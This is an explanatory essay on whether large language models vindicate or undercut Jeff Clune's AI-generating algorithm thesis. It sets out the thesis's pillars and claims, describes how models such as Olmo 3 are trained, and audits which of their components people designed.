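# Whether the success of large language models vindicates or undercuts the AI-generating algorithm thesis

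## The AI-generating algorithm thesis and how large language models are built

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, learns how to produce general AI, while people design as little of the process as possible. The term comes from Jeff Clune's essay *AI-GAs* (2019), where "general AI" means roughly AI at least as smart as humans. Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, thought such an algorithm was more likely to reach general AI first than people building it part by part, though he was highly uncertain. According to *Jeff Clune CV*, he is now a professor at the University of British Columbia and, since January 2026, a co-founder of a venture named Recursive.

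Large language models came to dominate AI after the essay appeared. They are neural networks (large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, or weights, which training tunes) that learn to predict text, and developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and use tools. They seem to fit the thesis badly, because researchers chose the layout of the networks and the rule by which they learn, and much of the training text came from people who wrote it for other reasons. The dispute starts with this apparent mismatch, because if human engineering and human text produced the most general AI so far, the path that Clune bet against seems to have won. Examining each component separately complicates this impression.

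### Two paths to general AI

Clune calls building AI by hand the manual path, and he thought that most machine-learning researchers were on it without saying so. It has two phases. In the first, researchers find the parts that intelligence might need, which Clune calls building blocks. A typical paper introduces one new building block or improves an old one. Examples include convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image; attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others; normalization schemes, which keep the numbers inside a network in a workable range; and optimizers such as Adam, which set how far each weight moves at each training step. Clune's table of building blocks has more than fifty entries, and he describes it as very partial. He asks how many essential ones have yet to be invented.

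In the second phase, researchers have to combine the parts, which Clune considered a daunting problem that the field rarely discussed. A version of one part may work well with some parts and badly with others, and there are a great many ways to connect them. An engineer would also struggle to find the faulty part among dozens or hundreds of interacting black boxes. The most ambitious integration efforts he cites had combined about six to thirteen building blocks. He also saw a social obstacle, because science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, whereas the second phase might need one very large team for years or decades, something like the Apollo program.

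The alternative is to have a learning algorithm both find the parts and fit them together. Clune expected that researchers would still supply some starting materials, such as neural networks with particular kinds of neuron, or populations of agents that each live in their own environment. He hypothesized that people would have fewer things to find this way, and that those things would be easier to find and combine. The two paths therefore differ in degree, and Clune predicted hybrid projects that would be hard to assign to either. He also described a third, the "mimic path", which copies animal brains in as much detail as possible, but set it aside as unlikely to be the fastest.

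### The three pillars

Clune divides the work of an AI-GA into three pillars: learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments.

A neural network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has, how many there are, and how they connect. In architecture search, an algorithm proposes many candidate networks, trains and tests them, and keeps the best as the starting point for more. In 2018, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used such a search to produce an image-recognition network that beat the best human designs of the time (Heaven, 2021, *Getting AI to create itself*). That search rearranged pieces that people had already invented. Real's next system, AutoML Zero, started from basic mathematical operations instead and arrived at a neural network and at gradient descent, the standard method for training one. As of Heaven's article, though,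 it had produced little that a human designer would not have.

The second pillar applies the same idea to learning itself. In meta-learning, a system trains on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. One method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), keeps gradient descent as the learning rule and searches for starting weights from which a few steps are enough to master any task in a given family. Another method trains a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. During a task, the network's weights stay fixed and only this state changes, so the network learns about the task through changes in its state. Training has in effect encoded a learning algorithm in the weights. By 2019, researchers had shown that, on simple tasks, such networks could learn to balance exploring a new environment against exploiting what they already knew.

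The third pillar is to automate the choice of tasks too. Clune's example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which he and colleagues at Uber built. POET describes an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged robot with a short list of numbers that set how hilly the ground is, how wide the gaps are, and how tall the tree stumps are.

1. A first agent trains on a flat, easy course.
2. Once it does well enough, POET copies the description of the course and changes it slightly.
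3. POET tests current agents on the new course. It discards the course if every agent finds it far too hard or if some agent finds it too easy.
4. A copy of the best agent moves to the new course and trains there, while training on the old courses continues.

Agents can also move between existing courses. Heaven reports that some agents settled into a half-kneeling shuffle on flat ground because it was good enough. After moving to rougher ground, where they had to find another way of moving, they returned to the flat course with a better walk.

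POET can only make environments that its list of numbers can describe. No setting of hills, gaps and stumps produces a door, a game of chess or a mathematics problem. Clune called this pillar the least studied and probably the hardest, and one difficulty is deciding what the environment generator (the program that makes the tasks) should aim for. It could aim for worlds that raise general intelligence, but that would require a measure of general intelligence that would be useless for most of the process. In an example Clune borrowed from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, nobody could breed bacteria towards human intelligence by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. He preferred an open-ended algorithm, one that keeps producing new and interesting things for as long as it runs, and expected that general AI would eventually emerge as the solution to some of the worlds it made. He said he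 did not know what reward would make a generator behave like that.

### Hand-made vision features and Darwinian evolution

Clune has two main grounds for expecting the learned route to work. One is that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in the history of machine learning. He considers computer vision the clearest case. In the early decades of AI, researchers tried to program entire vision systems by hand, with poor results. Later, they designed only the features, which are the measurements a program takes from an image, and a learning algorithm worked out how to use them. One such feature, HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), summarises each patch of an image by the directions in which brightness changes across it. Another, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), picks out distinctive points and describes them so that a program can find them again when the object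 appears larger, smaller or rotated. From around 2012, researchers had enough data and computing power to train networks that learned their own features from raw images. These networks performed better and worked on a much wider range of visual tasks. Clune reports the same sequence in speech recognition, touch and translation.

The history is sound, but in 2012 learning replaced only the hand-designed features. People kept designing the networks that learned them, and Clune remarks that they did so with especially intense effort from 2012 on. For the trend to lead to AI-GAs, it has to extend from what a network learns to the design of the learning system itself. In 2019 the evidence for that was much more recent. Architectures found by automated search had set records on standard image-classification tests, automatic methods were increasingly choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the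 learning rate), and meta-learning had worked on small problems. Clune's later lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, show a single arrow from "hand designed" to "learned" and put features, architectures, hyperparameters and reinforcement-learning algorithms all under it. That extrapolation is reasonable, but the replacement of HOG and SIFT by learned features is not enough to establish it.

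The other ground is Darwinian evolution. Clune writes that learning as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it already has. Organisms reproduce with variations and the better-adapted ones leave more offspring. This process, without understanding or a plan, produced the human mind from the simplest replicators. Along the way, organisms created niches for other organisms, as gazelles did for cheetahs and cheetahs did for the microbes inside them. Human intelligence arose as a solution to one set of challenges among many, not as a goal of evolution.

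This is an existence proof that an unintelligent process can produce general intelligence. It does not show whether one can do so quickly enough to matter to a research programme, since evolution used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation". He hopes that researchers can identify what made evolution productive and reproduce only that, saving many orders of magnitude of computing power, but he says that nobody yet knows all the ingredients. One success on one planet is also weak evidence of how often such processes succeed, which Clune lists among the questions that a working AI-GA would help to answer.

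### Outer and inner loops

Evolution also gives the simplest picture of how an AI-GA would be organised. Human skills come from two kinds of learning. Over millions of generations, natural selection shaped the genes that build a brain. Then, within a single lifetime, that brain learns skills such as speaking a language. The slow process that shapes the learner is the outer loop, and the learner's own fast learning on a new task is the inner loop. The outer loop produced brains that can take a few years to learn whichever language they grow up with, rather than brains that already know one.

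Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put this into mathematics. Let $p(T)$ be a collection of related tasks, for example telling two animals apart in photographs, where each species has only ten pictures. Let $\varphi$ stand for the knowledge that all the tasks share. The inner loop takes one task $T$, say cats against horses, starts from $\varphi$, and adjusts the learner's weights with the few training pictures available, which gives task-specific weights $\theta_T(\varphi)$. The outer loop looks for the $\varphi$ that makes this quick learning work best across all the tasks. Slightly simplified, it solves

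$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_T(\varphi),\, X_T^{\text{test}}\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}$ measures the errors on test pictures $X_T^{\text{test}}$ that the inner loop has not seen, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over tasks. The outer loop therefore scores a starting point by how well the learner does after it has learned, and its performance beforehand does not count.

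Clune uses the two loops to answer the obvious objection that a system which needs so much training must learn inefficiently. The outer loop is inefficient, but it can produce an efficient learner, just as evolution took an enormous number of lives to produce the brain that lets a doctor learn to recognise a new disease from very few cases. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, the outer loop's inefficiency is worth accepting to get a learner that needs few examples of the problems people care about.

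Because the argument draws so heavily on biology, readers tended to describe AI-GAs as an "evolutionary approach". Clune rejects the label for two reasons. The first is that evolutionary algorithms are only one of many methods that can drive the outer loop. MAML uses gradients, some of the recurrent-network experiments used policy gradients (a standard technique of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward), and Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose what to try next, might also work. The second is that many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods, and he feared they would write off AI-GAs by association. Only the first reason concerns what an AI-GA is, and it is enough to reject the label. Evolution shows that such a process can produce intelligence, but the thesis does not require anyone to imitate its method of search.

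### How developers build a language model

Developers of capable models often publish the finished weights but rarely the data and decisions behind them. Two recent projects released nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one, led by the Allen Institute for AI, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the other, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Both accounts agree with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the main stages of building a model.

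A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The word "learning" might be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

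Developers first choose an architecture, nearly always some form of the Transformer, a 2017 design that stacks many similar blocks. Each block has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average those tokens' values. This brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. The feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The largest K2-Horizon model stacks 61 such blocks and has about 375 billion parameters, also called weights. It uses only about 23 billion of them for any one token, because most blocks contain 192 small sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token to eight of them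 plus one that serves every token. DeepSeek-V4 also keeps the Transformer, but uses a newer optimizer and forms of attention that need less computation for very long inputs.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The weights start at random values. The model then reads an enormous body of text, and at every position an optimizer adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Zeng and colleagues write the quantity to minimize, the loss, as

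$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\log \pi\big(x^i_j \mid x^i_{<j};\,\theta\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $N$ is the number of documents, $m_i$ is the number of tokens in document $i$, and $\pi(x^i_j \mid x^i_{<j};\theta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $j$-th token of that document after reading the ones before it. A token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred, so confident mistakes raise the sum a lot. The sum falls only if the model predicts the text better, whether the next token depends on grammar, a fact about chemistry or arithmetic.

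Pretraining needs no human labels because the text contains its own answers, so the dataset can be very large. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, the largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Pretraining data now also includes synthetic text, of which the K2-Horizon team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens. Many developers now add a shorter stage called mid-training, which keeps the same loss but uses more carefully selected data. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more reasoning, code and long documents, and increased the length of text the model can handle at once in steps to 512,000 tokens.

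The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. If asked a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts paired with good responses, from human experts or a stronger model, and continue training with the same kind of loss, computed only on the response tokens. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as shaping how the model responds more than teaching it new raw abilities.

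In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses instead of training on fixed answers. Something scores these responses, and an optimizer changes the weights so that high-scoring ones become more likely. The aim is $\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta}}[R(x)]$, the highest average reward $R$ over the texts $x$ that the model generates. The reward can come from human preferences. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to email a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite explanation and another is "Just say you were busy". A person marks the better one, and from many such pairs a second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores. Its training assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference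 into a number between zero and one, with equal scores giving even odds. In other cases a program can compute the reward, for instance by checking whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests.

For models that act as agents, reinforcement learning takes place in an environment. During K2-Horizon's training, the model worked in a sandboxed computer, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team trained five specialists (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate), merged their weights into one model, and then applied supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek instead fine-tuned its specialists before applying reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to match their output probabilities on text that the single model had generated. Ettinger and colleagues added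 a stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

All this later work takes much less time than pretraining. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The base model took about 47 of those days, and fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning took the other nine.

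## What the thesis predicted and what would count for or against it

Little in this process looks like an AI-GA. How much that counts against Clune depends on which of his claims is being judged. He made at least six in 2019, and was nearly certain of some but openly unsure of others.

### Six claims

The table gives each claim in Clune's words, with an example of something that would count against it.

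| Claim | Wording in 2019 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-GA can produce general AI | "we know it can work" | A proof that no affordable amount of computing is enough |
| Learned systems eventually beat hand-designed ones | "hand-designed solutions eventually are replaced by more effective, learned solutions" | Hand-designed parts staying ahead long after computing became cheap |
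| The AI-GA path will probably reach general AI first | "more likely that the AI-GA path will produce general AI first", with "high uncertainty" | General AI arriving from parts that people found and combined |
| The manual path needs very many parts and a huge team | "dozens or hundreds that may be required"; "something akin to an Apollo program" | Small teams building very capable systems from a few parts |
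| The manual path gives the more useful systems for now | "the manual path will produce higher-performing AI systems" in the "near to middle term" | An AI-GA outperforming hand-built systems within a few years |
| Simulated worlds are enough | "AI-GAs are a bet on learning in simulated worlds" | General AI that could not have come about without human data |

A reader can accept some of these and reject others. For instance, learned systems might always outperform hand-designed ones eventually, but people might still build general AI by hand first, because the learned route needs computing power that does not exist yet. Clune wrote that if vastly more computing power appeared overnight, he would be much more confident that AI-GAs would produce general AI first, and that the shortage favours the manual path, which uses computing power more efficiently. He still leaned towards AI-GAs, partly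 because they could easily use extra computing power as it became available, and because a small team could start on one immediately, without waiting for others to find all the parts and combine them.

Clune conceded the near to middle term to the manual path, expecting hand-built systems to do better than any AI-GA, though he did not say for how many years. He based this on a comparison with computer vision before 2012, when HOG and SIFT gave better results than fully learned systems.

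Clune's advice on research funding requires even weaker assumptions than the race claim. He thought that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs producing general AI first would justify a corresponding share of investment, and he said that his main aim was not to show that one path was better or faster. Evidence against the race claim would therefore have to be overwhelming to affect this advice.

Clune wrote in the essay that no amount of computing spent on training a machine to recognise images, play Go or generate text would suddenly make it sentient. Counting this as a failed prediction about language models would be too hasty, although it looks like one.

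His remark is about sentience, which has no agreed test, and he did not predict in it how capable a text-trained system would become.

### Clauses that change how the evidence counts

Clune considered that the manual path might need only a few parts, much as physicists have sometimes replaced many separate theories with one simpler framework. If everything ended up being learned from a few basic principles, he thought, the work would look more like an AI-GA than like finding and combining parts. He concluded that "true unification would validate" the AI-GA approach. Supporters of the thesis can therefore cite the simplicity of language models, although whether the models count in its favour depends on how much of them people designed.

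Clune's bet on simulated worlds did not rule out human data. In the essay, he suggested that "the environment generator could be given access to the Internet", where it could make tasks out of real images, videos of people and animals, textbook problems and existing benchmarks. He expected this to speed up the third pillar and to produce AI that understands people better. But the generator would use human data as raw material for tasks, whereas language models learn from human text directly. This difference matters to the dispute over whether he changed the thesis when he later added a fourth pillar, pretraining on human data.

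Clune also wrote that "each path would catalyze the other", which in context meant that a general AI from either path could speed up research on the other. Elsewhere he predicted more broadly that discoveries on each path would help the others along the way. Only this broader prediction covers language models that help AI-GA research before general AI exists. Such help is poor evidence about which path will reach general AI first, since he expected it whichever path was ahead.

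Finally, he expected hybrid projects, and if one of them produced general AI, observers could disagree about which path had produced it, because there is no rule for deciding.

### When an observation vindicates or undercuts a claim

An observation vindicates a claim, to some degree, if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. It undercuts the claim if it is likelier when the claim is false. If it is about equally likely either way, it leaves the claim untouched. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

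$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

Here $H$ is the claim, $\neg H$ is its negation and $E$ is the observation. The first fraction on the right is the odds on the claim before the observation. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Their product is the odds after the observation. A likelihood ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from one, the stronger the evidence.

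An observation that fits a claim may fit the opposite claim just as well, so fit alone is a weak test. If language models belong to the manual path, their success fits Clune's prediction that this path would produce the more useful systems for a while. It fits equally well with the view that the manual path will also reach general AI first. Their success therefore supports the near-term prediction but gives very little reason to side with either Clune or his critics on which path will get there first.

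The success of large language models is almost no evidence for or against the claim that an AI-GA can work. People could probably have trained a good text predictor whether or not an algorithm could produce general AI with little human design.

Simulated worlds are a harder case, because Clune's hypothesis can be read as a claim about what is possible or as a bet about where to put effort. He suggested that general AI could come entirely from virtual worlds and then learn efficiently in the real one. The success of systems trained on human text does not show that this is impossible. But it counts against the bet, because rapid progress from human text is more likely if simulated worlds were not the quickest place to start.

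### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose someone in 2019 was 60% sure that the AI-GA path would reach general AI first. Clune gave no figure, but he called the two approaches "roughly equally promising" and leaned towards AI-GAs, so a little over half seems fair. This person then learns that language models, treated here as products of the manual path, lead in 2026 and that they needed few parts. All the probabilities below are illustrative.

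| Observation | Probability if the AI-GA path wins | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the race claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models lead in 2026 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 56% |
| They needed few parts | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34% |

The current lead of hand-built AI barely lowers confidence in the thesis, because Clune's near-term concession makes such a lead likely even if AI-GAs win later. The odds that AI-GAs win fall from 1.5 to about 1.26, or from 60% to about 56%. Had Clune predicted that AI-GAs would already be ahead, the probability of seeing this lead if they eventually win might have been 0.20 instead of 0.80, and confidence would have dropped to 24%. A continued lead would count more against the thesis as time passes. Seven years after the essay, a hand-built lead is unsurprising if AI-GAs are going to win, but thirty years would be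 hard to call the middle term.

The number of parts matters more because one reason for the race claim depends on it. If a few parts are enough, people have less to find and combine, so the manual path is more likely to win. Evidence that a few parts are enough would therefore count against the claim that AI-GAs will come first.

The number of building blocks in a language model depends on how finely one counts. Clune's table of building blocks is a convenient measure because it lists even small items separately, such as learning-rate schedules and ways of setting the starting weights. By a rough count, a typical language model uses ten to fifteen of the table's more than fifty entries, including attention, layer normalization and an optimizer like Adam. It doesn't use capsules, spatial transformers, neuromodulation or most of the others. Developers have added parts that are not in the table,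 such as expert sub-networks, but the total is still much closer to the six to thirteen parts in the integration projects Clune cited than to hundreds.

The Apollo comparison holds up better on money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $412 billion on capital investments in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP, according to the news site TechInformed. But not all of that was for AI, and much of it paid for buildings and chips, whereas Clune's comparison was about the size of the team. Some models also cost far less, with the whole training run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 costing under $3 million. The expense of the largest models therefore only weakly supports his account of why the manual path would be hard.

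Two objections could change the second row. First, general AI may need many parts that language models lack, in which case their simplicity is weaker evidence about the rest of the path. Someone persuaded by this might use 0.30 and 0.40 and end up at 49%. Second, if the unification clause means that a system with few parts counts as an AI-GA, simplicity becomes more likely in the cases where AI-GAs win, and the ratio rises above one. The first row would change too, since language models would no longer be a lead for the manual path. The direction of the evidence therefore depends on whether language models count as AI-GAs, which choosing different probabilities can't settle.

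### Whether the race is over

Language models can only have beaten AI-generating algorithms to general AI if general AI already exists. Clune's 2019 definition of general AI was rough. In 2023 he offered one that is easier to measure, AI that does half of the work people were paid for in 2023. Fixing the year keeps the target from shifting as new kinds of job appear. In December 2022 he put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 30%. In March 2023 he kept that figure but said he might now be slightly more aggressive. He also said that the date depends on the definition, and that it would be later if AI had to beat people at everything they do.

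General AI had not arrived by the second half of 2026, judging by how well AI agents did paid work. The most direct test is a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). An AI agent attempts each project, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out and on 15.8% by July 2026, less than a year later. The agent that reached 15.8% used Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, reached 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

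Scores that rise this fast may soon pass 50%, but they do not measure the share of paid work that AI does. The projects are all remote, so they leave out nursing, building and most other physical work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a digital job from end to end. Automated marking can also make the gap look smaller than it is. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

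Surveys of use also suggest that the halfway mark is some distance away. TechInformed reported that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43% of US workers used AI on the job in early 2026, but that this use took up only 5.2% of all work hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in summer 2026 and found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and that this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

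Hours of use measure AI's work imperfectly, because a person may get three hours' worth of work out of one hour with an AI, and an agent may work while nobody is watching. But if AI were doing half of the work that people did in 2023, employment or output per worker should look very different. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), mostly completed in June 2026, found only small effects on the labour market and on productivity growth.

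The race is still open by Clune's measure. Someone who judges a system by the hardest problems it can solve, rather than by the share of ordinary work it does, could reasonably say that general AI is already here. The race would then be over, and the winner would be whichever path language models belong to.

Clune's 30% forecast will not settle much either. If general AI arrives by 2030, that will favour a forecaster who said 60% over Clune by only two to one. If it does not, that will favour Clune by 1.75 to one. More importantly, the forecast is about the date, so neither outcome would show which path was faster.

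### Claims that no observation could refute

No failed project could refute the claim that an AI-GA can work. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, so a supporter can always say that the next attempt needs more computing power. Clune allowed for failure when he wrote that the research would be valuable "even if creating an AI-GA ultimately proves impossible". For a research programme, it matters whether an AI-GA can work with the computing power that people can afford. Testing that would require a budget and a date, which Clune did not give.

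"Eventually" also makes the claim about learned systems impossible to refute, because any part that people still design by hand may yet be replaced by a learned one. Evidence could still make the claim improbable. A hand-designed part is more likely to survive decades of thorough automated search with cheap computing if learning does not always beat hand design.

The thesis can be tested even though it allows for both a large and a small number of parts. If the manual path needs hundreds, it will be slow and AI-GAs may overtake it. If it needs only a few, the unification clause can turn it into an AI-GA. But Clune required that everything be learned from the few principles, so a short list of parts that people designed would not qualify. He also said that an AI-GA would probably try to learn everything in his table of building blocks. A critic can therefore check whether people or an algorithm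 supplied each entry that a system uses.

Using the clause also has a drawback, because a defender must accept all the consequences of whichever classification they choose. If language models count as AI-GAs, then the AI-GA path produced the most useful systems within a few years, and the near-term prediction was wrong. If they belong to the manual path, that prediction was right, but their small number of parts counts against the race claim.

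The race claim would be refutable if it came with a definition of general AI, such as a system that can do half of paid work, and a rule for deciding which approach produced it first. One possible rule is that the AI-generating approach counts as first only if algorithms found most of the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. If people had designed most of each, the claim would be false. If people had designed the architecture while algorithms generated the environments, the thesis would be right about one pillar and wrong about another.

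## Whether a large language model is hand-designed or learned

### The case that language models undercut the thesis

The simplest argument against Clune has three premises:

1. People designed the pipeline that produces a large language model.
2. That pipeline has produced the most general AI so far.
3. The thesis implied that a learned pipeline would do this.

If all three are true, Clune was wrong about the biggest development in AI since his essay.

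The second premise is hard to dispute. No system that generates its own architecture, learning algorithm and tasks has anything like the range of the best agent built on a language model. That agent can complete about one in six freelance projects across 23 fields, whereas POET's agents learned to cross obstacle courses.

The third premise is weak as it stands, because Clune expected hand-built systems to do better for some time. A critic can strengthen it by challenging his reasons instead of his timetable. Clune expected the manual path to need many parts and automated search to take over designing architectures. If few parts were enough and people still design the architectures, there is less reason to think that AI-GAs will do better later. This version of the argument relies heavily on the first premise, so it matters which parts of a language model people designed.

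### Which parts of Olmo 3 people designed

Olmo 3 is a good model to check because Ettinger and colleagues documented every stage of its training. The Allen Institute has since released five newer models (*Introducing Olmicro*, November 2026), but these are base models with at most 2.7 billion parameters.

The table covers the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. A part counts as designed if people chose it or copied it from an earlier human choice. It counts as tuned by search if people defined the options and a score, then used the option that scored best in systematic trials. It counts as learned if training produced it.

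| Component | Origin | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Designed | Predict the next token |
| Tokenizer | Designed rule, vocabulary computed from text | Same as Olmo 2's, which derives from one of OpenAI's |
| Layout of the network | Designed | 64 blocks, with 5,120 numbers for each token |
| Attention | Designed | Three layers in four look back at most 4,096 tokens; the fourth looks at everything |
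| Normalization | Designed | RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size |
| Activation function | Designed, around a function that a search found | SwiGLU |
| Optimizer | Designed | A gradient method with hand-set safeguards, such as a cap on the size of each gradient |
| Hyperparameters | Designed for pretraining, tuned by search later | Pretraining settings mostly follow Olmo 2; the team tried four learning rates for fine-tuning |
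| Data filtering | Designed rules and learned classifiers | Mostly hand-written rules cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion |
| Data mixture | Tuned by search | Small trial models compared different mixtures |
| Reward | Designed rules and a learned judge | Programs check mathematics, code and instructions; a language model scores chat |
| Weights | Learned | 32 billion numbers |

People fully designed five of the twelve components. Another five mix human design with search or learning. Of the remaining two, the data mixture came mainly from search and the weights came entirely from training.

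The search for the data mixture worked like this. The team had more than nine trillion tokens of text and wanted to use about six trillion. It trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens apiece, and gave every model a different random mixture of sources. The rule of thumb was five models per source, so 24 web topics needed about 120 models. The team scored each model in bits per byte, which is the number of bits that the model would need to encode each byte of a correct answer, so lower is better. From these results it fitted a formula for each task that predicted the score from the mixture, and then looked for the mixture with the best predicted average. In symbols, it solved roughly

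$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\qquad w_i\,T\le r\,N_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of source $i$, $\hat f_k(w)$ is the predicted score on task $k$, $K$ is the number of tasks, $T$ is the total number of tokens to train on, and $N_i$ is the number available from source $i$. The last condition prevents any source from being repeated more than $r$ times, where $r$ was about four to seven. The final mixture contains 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from a pool of 34 billion, so those pages appear about four and a half times on average. In a test of the web-text mixture on billion-parameter models, the average score improved by 0.056 bits per byte, although scores on 13 of the 54 tasks got slightly worse.

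This is a small outer loop, in which the search adjusts the training data and each trial model then learns from it. But people chose the topics and tasks, and in one round they set the share of computer code at a quarter by hand. They also overrode an algorithm that had grouped the benchmarks by similarity, moving some of them to other groups. After a sweep of learning rates produced several candidate models, the team asked each one informal questions before choosing, a step that Ettinger and colleagues call a "vibe-test".

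The reinforcement-learning rule shows even more handwork, and it is the part that Clune's second pillar would have an algorithm discover. Olmo 3 uses a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a verifier gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. Training then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

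$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The original method also divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly once in eight tries, and an easier one four times in eight. The division raises the value for a correct answer from 0.875 to about 2.65 on the hard question, and from 0.5 to 1 on the easier one. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division because it gave too much weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never got right. This was one of seven changes they made to the method, most of them borrowed from other groups. This work closely resembles the first phase of Clune's manual path, in which researchers improve one building block at a time.

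Olmo 3 uses about fifteen entries from Clune's table of building blocks, including skip connections (which let information bypass a layer), regularization, variance reduction and curriculum learning. People supplied the basic form of all of them, and search or automatic measurement set the details of only a few, such as the later learning rates and part of the curriculum. For the 7-billion-parameter version, for example, the team had the model try each reinforcement-learning problem eight times and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

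Clune's table also contains entries that look much less like engineering, such as planning, causal reasoning, theory of mind (understanding what others believe and want) and models of the world. Nobody built a module for any of these into Olmo 3, so whatever ability it has in them came from training. People disagree about how much of this ability language models have. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that they have the best world models in AI so far. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, replied that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Nobody hand-coded the ability that Sutton grants them either.

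The first premise is false of a language model's knowledge and skills, which are learned, but largely true of the machinery that acquires them. The thesis concerns that machinery, so the premise is true enough for the critic's argument. Measured by size, a language model is almost entirely learned, since the 32 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas the settings for the architecture fit in a short table. But size is the wrong measure here, because the image-recognition networks of 2012 were also almost entirely learned in that sense, and Clune regarded their hand-designed architectures as something that learning had yet to replace.

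### Architecture search since 2019

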